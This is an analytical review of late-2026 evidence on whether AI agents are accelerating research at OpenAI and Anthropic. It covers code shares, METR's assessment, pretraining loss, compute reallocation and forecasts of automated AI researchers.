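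The most persuasive sign that agents save researchers time, though a modest one, is a drop in requests for human help at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Each question an agent answers saves time for both the person who would have asked it and the colleague who would have replied. The drop in requests is more persuasive than token counts because researchers can use ten times as many tokens without getting more done, but are unlikely to stop asking for help unless they have found another way to fix their problems.

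### Anthropic's code and success rates

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. A widely shared post claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected this claim, since the figure is a share of code, not of engineers.

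If Claude's share of at least 80% and the eightfold rise in code per engineer applied to the same engineer, Claude would be writing at least 6.4 times as much code as that engineer once wrote alone, and the engineer could still be writing up to 1.6 times the old amount. So most of Claude's code is in addition to what people used to write, and line counts don't measure how much of it was needed. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason for padding, though models can pad code without any incentive.

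Anthropic's evidence on code quality is mostly staff opinion. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but they don't all agree. Firmer evidence comes from a test in which the company ran its automated reviewer on past changes to its code. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs in the original review, so this is a real gain in checking. However, the analysis looked back at known failures, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms.

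Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In these tasks, the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

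Another copy of Claude counted a session as a success only if the agent had clearly succeeded without needing corrections. This standard is stricter than OpenAI's, which counts a task as successful even if a person had to intervene, so the two companies' percentages aren't comparable. But engineers don't correct mistakes they don't notice, and the judge may miss those mistakes too. The mix of tasks also changes over time. People learn which problems an agent can handle, which raises the success rate, but they also hand over harder ones as models improve, which lowers it. A rise of 50 points is too large for these shifts alone to explain, but the exact success rate means little.

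In September 2026 Anthropic proposed standard measures for all leading laboratories. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates its compute. On the first measure, Claude was leading 26% of the research and development on Anthropic's models. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, explain that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision.

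Claude writes 80% of the code but leads only 26% of the work, so the first figure alone can overstate its contribution. If the work Claude leads took no time and the rest went on as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people spend time supervising the work it does.

Google DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories do not seem to have published comparable records. Google's AlphaEvolve figures measure the benefit directly, but only for one system, so they cannot show how much Google's researchers now rely on agents.

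### Where the extra activity goes

An agent's work speeds up progress only if its tokens become working code, the code makes useful experiments possible, some of those experiments yield findings, and the findings improve a real model. Companies publish most about the first two steps, where growth has been fastest.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number had risen along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its compute had also grown a great deal. More compute would have allowed more experiments even without agents, so the rise can't be credited to agents alone.

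The November charts make the agents' contribution look smaller. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets them as showing that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, even though researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900% since July. Code per contributor had also risen steeply, and a naive reading would suggest researchers were eight times as productive.

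The plateau is roughly what one would expect if chips now limit the number of experiments. OpenAI had warned in September that compute might become more important as other bottlenecks disappeared. The plateau also fits models in which extra labour is worth less and less without more compute for experiments. However, the count gives every experiment equal weight. If agents help a researcher choose better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts or analyse the results more thoroughly, the team could learn much more from the same ten experiments a week. The experiments might also be larger than before. The plateau is therefore decent evidence against an eightfold speedup but does little to rule out a doubling.

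Anthropic drew a similar distinction for itself. Its August 2026 risk report said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code and that AI was significantly speeding up internal research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Yet the company did not believe that research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. By then it had reported eight times as much code and a staff poll in which the median answer was four times as much output. The people best placed to judge these figures evidently thought that most of the extra activity did not produce extra progress.

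That judgement changed within three months. In its stock-market listing document, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra reported in early November. To meet the threshold, overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. Neither condition measures lines of code. The second requires evidence that activity logs don't contain, which is one reason METR's inside assessment relied on much more than logs.

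### Environments and graders in the logs

Neither company reports how much AI contributes to building training environments or graders. OpenAI comes closest, but its third phase combines code with datasets, so it could include an agent writing a grader for contract drafting, cleaning a collection of web pages or speeding up a training program. Growth in that category therefore can't show whether models have taken over any of the work of extending reinforcement learning to new domains.

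Separating datasets from code would help only a little, because coding-agent logs probably miss much of the activity. When a laboratory buys a simulated office from a supplier, the lawyers and programmers who built it will have worked elsewhere, with their own tools. When a model writes 10,000 tasks or grades millions of attempts, a training program may send the requests directly, without a coding agent. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all agent use.

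Evidence elsewhere of how people and models divide this work is scattered. One example is DeepSeek's programmed environments for V3.2, though the company has not disclosed how many hours of human work went into them. Anthropic notes that people created the scoring rubric for its weak-to-strong experiment. OpenAI lists writing evaluations among the steps that can delay the whole research process, but does not report a separate success rate for it. These examples are consistent with models doing much of the building while people define what counts as success, as the environment builders also described, but they are too few to show whether the human share is shrinking.

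The number of expert hours spent on each field from year to year is missing here, as it is from the builders' interviews. A company could publish this figure without revealing its methods.

### A restriction on reinforcement learning

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice restricted reinforcement learning because of security concerns about its own agents and its most capable models. The restrictions created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and researchers can see what follows.

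OpenAI imposed the first restriction on 20 July, when it temporarily shut down the container service it uses for training and then restored it with tighter controls. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted the new Astra models to more secure research environments.

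Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to all other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall. It does not give the underlying amounts, but these percentages are enough to work out the proportions. If the other models' 17.2% rise equalled 85% of Astra's 59.2% fall, they must have had almost three times as much compute as Astra beforehand. With the starting total set at 100, the change looks like this:

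| Models | Before 7 August | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 25 | 10 |
| All others | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

A restriction that more than halved the compute for the newest models reduced total compute by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other runs ready. This fits the backlog that one of Forethought's interviewees described, and it is better evidence than the interviewee's account because it shows what people did when chips became available.

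Two other factors could explain part of the shift. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown, so the allocation to other models might have risen in August anyway. Most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August had gone to testing the new security measures, so if some of those tests had finished, Astra's allocation would have fallen without any new restriction. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers' own accounts agree. Data from a single week at one company can't rule out the other explanations.

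The replacement runs may also have been worth less than the ones they replaced. Researchers would presumably have already used the chips for the other models if they had thought that was the best use of them. The total therefore shows that the chips stayed busy, but not how much progress OpenAI lost. Some findings from weaker models carry over to stronger ones, but others do not, as in Anthropic's trial at production scale.

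The episode matters for proposals to slow AI down. IFP, an American think tank, suggests that if automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk, governments should encourage companies to move resources from dangerous activities into applications or safety research. At OpenAI, most of the compute seems to have moved into training and experiments on other models. A rule that only forbids one kind of training might have a similar result, so governments would need to consider where the chips go as carefully as the restriction itself.

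OpenAI's restriction on training its best models is of limited use as a test of the forecast, because the published figures do not show how it affected the help researchers got from agents. A better test would be a week in which a company's coding agents stopped working while its chips kept running. If the number of good experiments fell by half, that would be strong evidence of how much the agents had been contributing. Outages happen, and companies must have the data, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a comparison.

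### Why companies publish some figures and withhold others

Both companies sell the coding agents that their researchers use, so records of heavy internal use also serve as advertising. OpenAI had also publicly promised an automated research intern by September 2026, which gave it an incentive to conclude that it had built one.

But Anthropic also has some reason to place itself just below its threshold for dramatic acceleration, because that threshold helps determine which safeguards it must adopt. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was also preparing for what could be the largest stock offering in history. Investors like to hear about fast progress, but a company can be sued for exaggerating it in a listing document or for leaving out a risk. One would expect wording like "may imminently meet" under those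 pressures.

Both companies were also arguing for a slower pace at the time. Fortune (2026) covered OpenAI's September report together with a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted a slowdown. Anthropic released its measures days after its chief executive had called for one. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to narrow the gap between what laboratories and the public know. This aim may well be sincere, but anyone who wants governments to act on an acceleration also has a reason to show that it is happening.

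The larger distortion probably comes from what companies leave out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is plausible, and it implies a lasting bias in the public record, because details of which discoveries improved a model, and by how much, are both the best evidence of progress and the most useful to a competitor. Companies can freely publish the number of lines of code merged because competitors can learn almost nothing from it.

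Outside inspection could correct some of this. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its internal risk teams, partly so that they can monitor the new measures. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track and publish their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify. But OpenAI's total compute barely changed in August while the mix of models changed a great deal, so an inspector who counted chips would also need to see what each group of them was training.

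## Capability trends and the dispute over their cause

Company records show how much work agents do, but the forecast is about how fast models improve. By late 2026, several measures showed models improving faster than before, and most of the argument was about what caused the speedup.

### Fitting a trend with a break

To detect a change of pace, an analyst plots each model's score against its release date and fits two straight lines, one before and one after a break. The progress multiplier is the later slope divided by the earlier one. It depends on which models the analyst includes, where the break falls and how precise the scores are.

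Epoch AI's public ECI scores for Anthropic's models can illustrate this. The table puts the break at Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and measures the trend on each side using only the first and last models.

| First model | Last model | Points a year before | Points a year after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
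| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 12.9 | 18.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 8.6 | 22.4 | 2.6 |

The scores are also uncertain. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and that range alone could put the multiplier in the first row anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1. Fitting the lines to every model makes the result less sensitive to the first and last ones, but a company releases only a handful of models a year, so each line is fitted to few points.

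A confidence interval covers this kind of noise but not uncertainty about which models and benchmarks to include, so a careful analyst repeats the calculation with different choices. A trend with a break has more adjustable parameters than a single line, so it nearly always fits past data better, even if nothing has changed. A harder test is to fit the trend to early models and see how well it predicts later ones.

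### The break of 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI applied that harder test to four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the coding test WeirdML V2, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the next six months of results, then added one more model and repeated the process.

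Epoch AI found that three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. There was a one-off jump between the lines, and the slope for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On the ECI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

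A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. The index also has only about a year of data before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break in the trend.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where work can be graded easily and reliably. This supports the forecast's first premise, that performance rises where a grader can score attempts. It is weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because the acceleration began too early, in 2024. AI still slowed down the experienced developers in METR's first trial in early 2025, so it probably had not doubled the pace of whole laboratories the year before. The new training method is a much better explanation. Since a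 change of method alone can produce an acceleration of this size, a later acceleration would not be enough to show that AI had sped up research.

Time horizons also need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As models pass through the easier range, their progress will appear to speed up even if they are not improving any faster.

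The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

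### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of a second acceleration comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models for free, mostly to analyse data.

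Anthropic gave METR internal data on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain and benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which also includes Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

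Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

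- growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier period: 1.9 times
- 95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8
- range across alternative analyses: 1.1 to 2.9
- result when METR included models from all developers: 1.4

The confidence interval excludes 1, so the acceleration is unlikely to be noise if METR's main analysis is sound. But the lowest of the alternatives, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower result with all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, exaggerating the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so its own scores may be the better guide. The two indices also measure different things. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's.

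According to Mowshowitz, including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. With public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to refit METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the data quite well. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress ran about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. There are too few models to rule this out, and a jump would make some of the measured acceleration a one-off gain.

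METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. As Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the public version mentioned hiring as a cause, by dprkay's count, and one preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic also redacted.

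The doubling fits what Anthropic had already told METR in private. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup at less than double. Its central estimate in the private version was just under double, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than double. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

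METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so wishful reading of the data is a less likely explanation. The acceleration is reasonably well supported, though it may be closer to 1.5 times than to 2. The 80% is an informed guess that outsiders cannot check.

### The same method, arriving later

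Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025, a change OpenAI made in 2024. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this case in response to METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that dates from 2024. In Epoch AI's index, the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate that year but did in late 2025, and each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so one might expect Anthropic's acceleration to come from reinforcement learning too.

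This objection is serious, and METR partly agreed with it, since it thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the pace in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what has kept the pace up since then.

The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation poorly in one respect. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points above the company's previous best on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's scores then rose at only 8.6 points a year until September. If reasoning had the same effect there as at OpenAI, the faster improvement should have begun in February. nostalgebraist could reply that Anthropic introduced the method early in 2025 and scaled it up only later in the year. METR saw the data that would test this reply and was confident that training compute was not the cause. That counts against the reply if METR's figure for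 training compute included reinforcement learning.

The industry as a whole may also have sped up twice. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from then to June 2026. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, the same ratio METR found for all developers' models using a different method and baseline. But if Fable 5's true score is at the bottom of its interval, the ratio falls to about 1.05. The public data are therefore compatible with either a modest second acceleration or none.

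The shape of the trend is also weak evidence about its cause. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's progress is roughly straight on each side of the break, while one might expect steadily improving AI help to produce a curve. But as ideas get harder to find, even a straight line at the steeper slope takes growing help from AI. A year of noisy scores could also hide a curve.

### More experiments as well as faster researchers

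METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also uses compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success with research labour would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more experimental compute.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents for software progress, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If AI multiplies labour by four, each experiment becomes more valuable because researchers have more good ideas to test. If further compute costs the same as before, the company gains most by multiplying research compute by four as well, which restores the old balance. Labour then contributes a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14, and compute a factor of 4^0.45, or 1.87. Together they make software progress four times as fast. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for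 45%, whatever the size of the uplift.

Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%) to AI and 36% to research compute. METR had already attributed the remaining 20% to other causes.

The argument would also help to reconcile the spring estimates of labour uplift, roughly 1.5 to 2.5, with a doubled pace in the autumn. By Greenblatt's conversion, a doubled pace requires an uplift of about 5.3, but that figure is based on compute for experiments growing only at its usual rate. If compute rises in step with labour, an uplift of 2.5 is enough.

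The weakest assumption is that compute has a constant cost. A company that wants more chips for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training runs and paying customers. It takes them from the least valuable uses first, so each further transfer gives up more value. The table shows what happens in Tadepalli's model when AI quadruples labour and the cost of an additional unit of compute rises with every doubling of research compute. The results apply if the company adds compute until the last unit is barely worth its cost, and if further progress doesn't lose value.

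| Cost of additional compute after each doubling | Rise in research compute | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| Twice as high | 1.6 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |

AI's share of the whole acceleration passes one half once the cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling. Costs could easily rise that much when chips are scarce, so the claim that AI accounts for less than half is fragile even within the model. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli tested the assumption and found that AI would reach 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5 times per doubling. The table also gives 80% at that rate, but this is AI's share of the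 gain from labour and compute. Its share of the whole acceleration would be 64%.

OpenAI's records also suggest that compute does not simply follow labour. The number of experiments per researcher at the company had almost levelled off by November, while use of coding tools rose sharply. On the other hand, AI's share would be lower if labour and compute were poor substitutes. According to Barlark, one researcher METR interviewed described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

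It is also unclear whether Tadepalli should divide METR's 80% at all. If METR had already excluded the effect of extra experiments, dividing the 80% counts compute twice. Research compute was also growing long before AI was much help, so only growth above the old rate can explain an acceleration. Anthropic has started to publish how it allocates compute, but a snapshot from 2026 is not enough to tell whether the share for experiments has been rising faster than before.

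Part of the dispute is about what it means for AI to cause a gain. Suppose Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers faster. Without AI, the company would have had neither the faster labour nor the additional experiments, so in that sense AI caused the whole gain. If a regulator instead froze research compute and left the AI in place, only the gain from faster labour would remain. METR's 80% could therefore be a fair estimate of AI's effect in the first sense, and something between 44% and 64% a fair estimate of its effect with research compute frozen. The second estimate is the relevant one for a policy of limiting research compute, which Tadepalli thinks the argument favours.

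### OpenAI's pretraining record

Benchmarks become obsolete as models master them, but a base model's skill at predicting text can be tracked for years. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how little probability a model gives on average to the word fragments that come next, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on this measure in November 2026 and proposed using it as a basis for shared safety limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that publication gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

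*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that research at OpenAI is going seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must therefore grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow more than ten-million-fold a year, which is implausible. If it had been growing only 1.4-fold a year, the new rate would be about 11-fold,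 which is ordinary for the industry. The more likely explanation is that pretraining at OpenAI had barely been improving, unless the company changed its training data in a way that particularly helps with code like its own.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reaches a similar view from public information. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used its accumulated chips for several larger runs in quick succession. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The timing and the arithmetic both favour it. AI may have helped OpenAI to solve its pretraining problems, but the size of the break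 is no measure of how much.

The benchmark indices add to the doubt, since neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a matching break. METR uses the MCI in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better base model need not gain as much from reasoning at length. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its full reports.

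Anthropic answered in December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that researchers can use loss to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's concerns. Laboratories facing a limit on pretraining would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and they could spend the wait developing better training methods. In either case, research could continue while the loss curve stayed flat.

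### Public discoveries

If AI were making researchers everywhere much more productive, discoveries outside the laboratories should be speeding up too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for this speedup in public records of software vulnerabilities, mathematical results and algorithms. AI agents collected and analyzed the data. METR checked their work but warns that mistakes probably remain.

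Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. Reports for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and METR confirmed that AI had found 18 of them. Reports for the download tool cURL rose from 9 to 36 by late June. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly, so counting discoveries overstates their practical importance.

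METR found some acceleration in mathematics but thought it was hard to measure. The monthly number of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, though paper counts are a poor proxy for discoveries. METR's caution is already out of date, because AI has solved several famous problems since the summer.

METR found no appreciable acceleration in algorithmic progress across seven records, including two contests in training neural networks quickly, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of the commercial optimizer Gurobi. AI had contributed five improvements to one of the training contests, the NanoGPT speedrun, but they made up a fairly small share of the total. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Gurobi's last four annual releases made it 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster, and none of the announcements credited AI.

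This category is the most relevant to the forecast because AI research is supposed to produce better algorithms. A program's speed is at least as easy to check as a security flaw, so easy grading alone cannot explain why vulnerabilities surged. People may have spent far more on AI searches for flaws, or flaws may be more common than large improvements to code that experts have tuned for years.

The finding is only weak evidence against an acceleration inside AI companies. Some of the records change once a year or less, and all of them stop in August. Laboratories have good reason to keep better training methods secret. Anthropic also limited how much its public Fable 5 model would help with frontier model development, so outsiders may have had less capable help than its own researchers. The contests also use small programs on fixed hardware, and a speedrun with a fixed dataset cannot measure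 gains from better data, which may have produced much of the recent progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that better data made small-scale pretraining 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better models and training methods.

### Separating out new training domains

None of these trends isolates the effect of extending reinforcement learning to new domains. The ECI and AECI combine many benchmarks into one score, so a model's score can rise because it got better at old fields, learned new ones, or both. METR's conclusion about Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, which tend to be ones that already had good graders. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

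The closest thing to a clean comparison is between GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years. Much of the gain must have come from reinforcement learning. But the comparison covers everything OpenAI changed after pretraining, including the training method, the amount of compute, the time the model spends on each answer and the range of tasks, so it doesn't show how much the wider range of tasks contributed.

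WeirdML V2, by contrast, is useful because its trend stayed steady. If laboratories did neglect the kind of work it tests, this suggests that an acceleration in trained fields does not automatically spread to others. If the WeirdML trend broke soon after a laboratory began training on similar tasks, with no break in comparable fields it still neglected, that would be good evidence for domain extension. Outsiders cannot look for this pattern because laboratories do not disclose when they add a field.

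A more direct experiment could adapt the method of Patel and Han, who trained models on many combinations of yearly datasets and yearly training recipes to separate the effects of the two. A laboratory could use one reinforcement learning method to train separate copies of one base model on the environments it had in 2024, 2025 and 2026, then test each copy in both old and new fields. If it had also recorded whether people or models built each environment, it could work out how much of the improvement came from the model-built ones.

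## Forecasts of where the feedback leads

Several well-informed forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within about two years. However, they are predicting different milestones, and a company could reach one well before another.

In spring 2026 Clark thought it at least 60% likely that, before 2029, some AI system would plausibly be able to build its own successor without human help. Such a system could still be slower at research than a good human team.

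OpenAI has set a target of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a stricter test. It says a "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Cotra's rough extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that Claude leads.

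| Forecast | Made in | What should happen | By when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Spring 2026 | A system could build its own successor | End of 2028 (60% or more) | Public benchmarks |
| OpenAI | By January 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | The company's own plans |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers beat the best human team | 2027 (likely) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
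| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 (35–65%) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Todd | November 2026 | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 (plausible) | Anthropic's automation figures |

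Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he based his forecast mainly on public information, and he made it months before METR found that the company's pace had roughly doubled. He thought AI could already automate much or all of AI engineering, but he acknowledged that his forecast was weaker on research, because he did not know how much of it AI could do and saw only preliminary signs of creative ideas.

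### Extrapolating from a doubled pace

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This fits METR's guess about AI's share of the speedup, which implies a pace of about 1.2 without AI, since 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. They then extend several trends until the superhuman AI researcher arrives:

- AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line: July or September 2027
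- the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation: late 2027
- the labour uplift that staff report: mid-2028
- the gain in research output from each point on the capabilities index: July or December 2027
- the group's full model, using only simulated histories that reach 1.7 by November 2026: February 2027

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the methods use about a year of data from one company, and one mistake in that data could shift several of the dates together. The first three methods also leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates are too late if the feedback is real.

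I would put little weight on the February 2027 date. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Keeping only the simulations that reached that acceleration means relying on a few extreme settings of a model that had just failed. Lifland and colleagues investigated why it failed but reached no firm conclusion.

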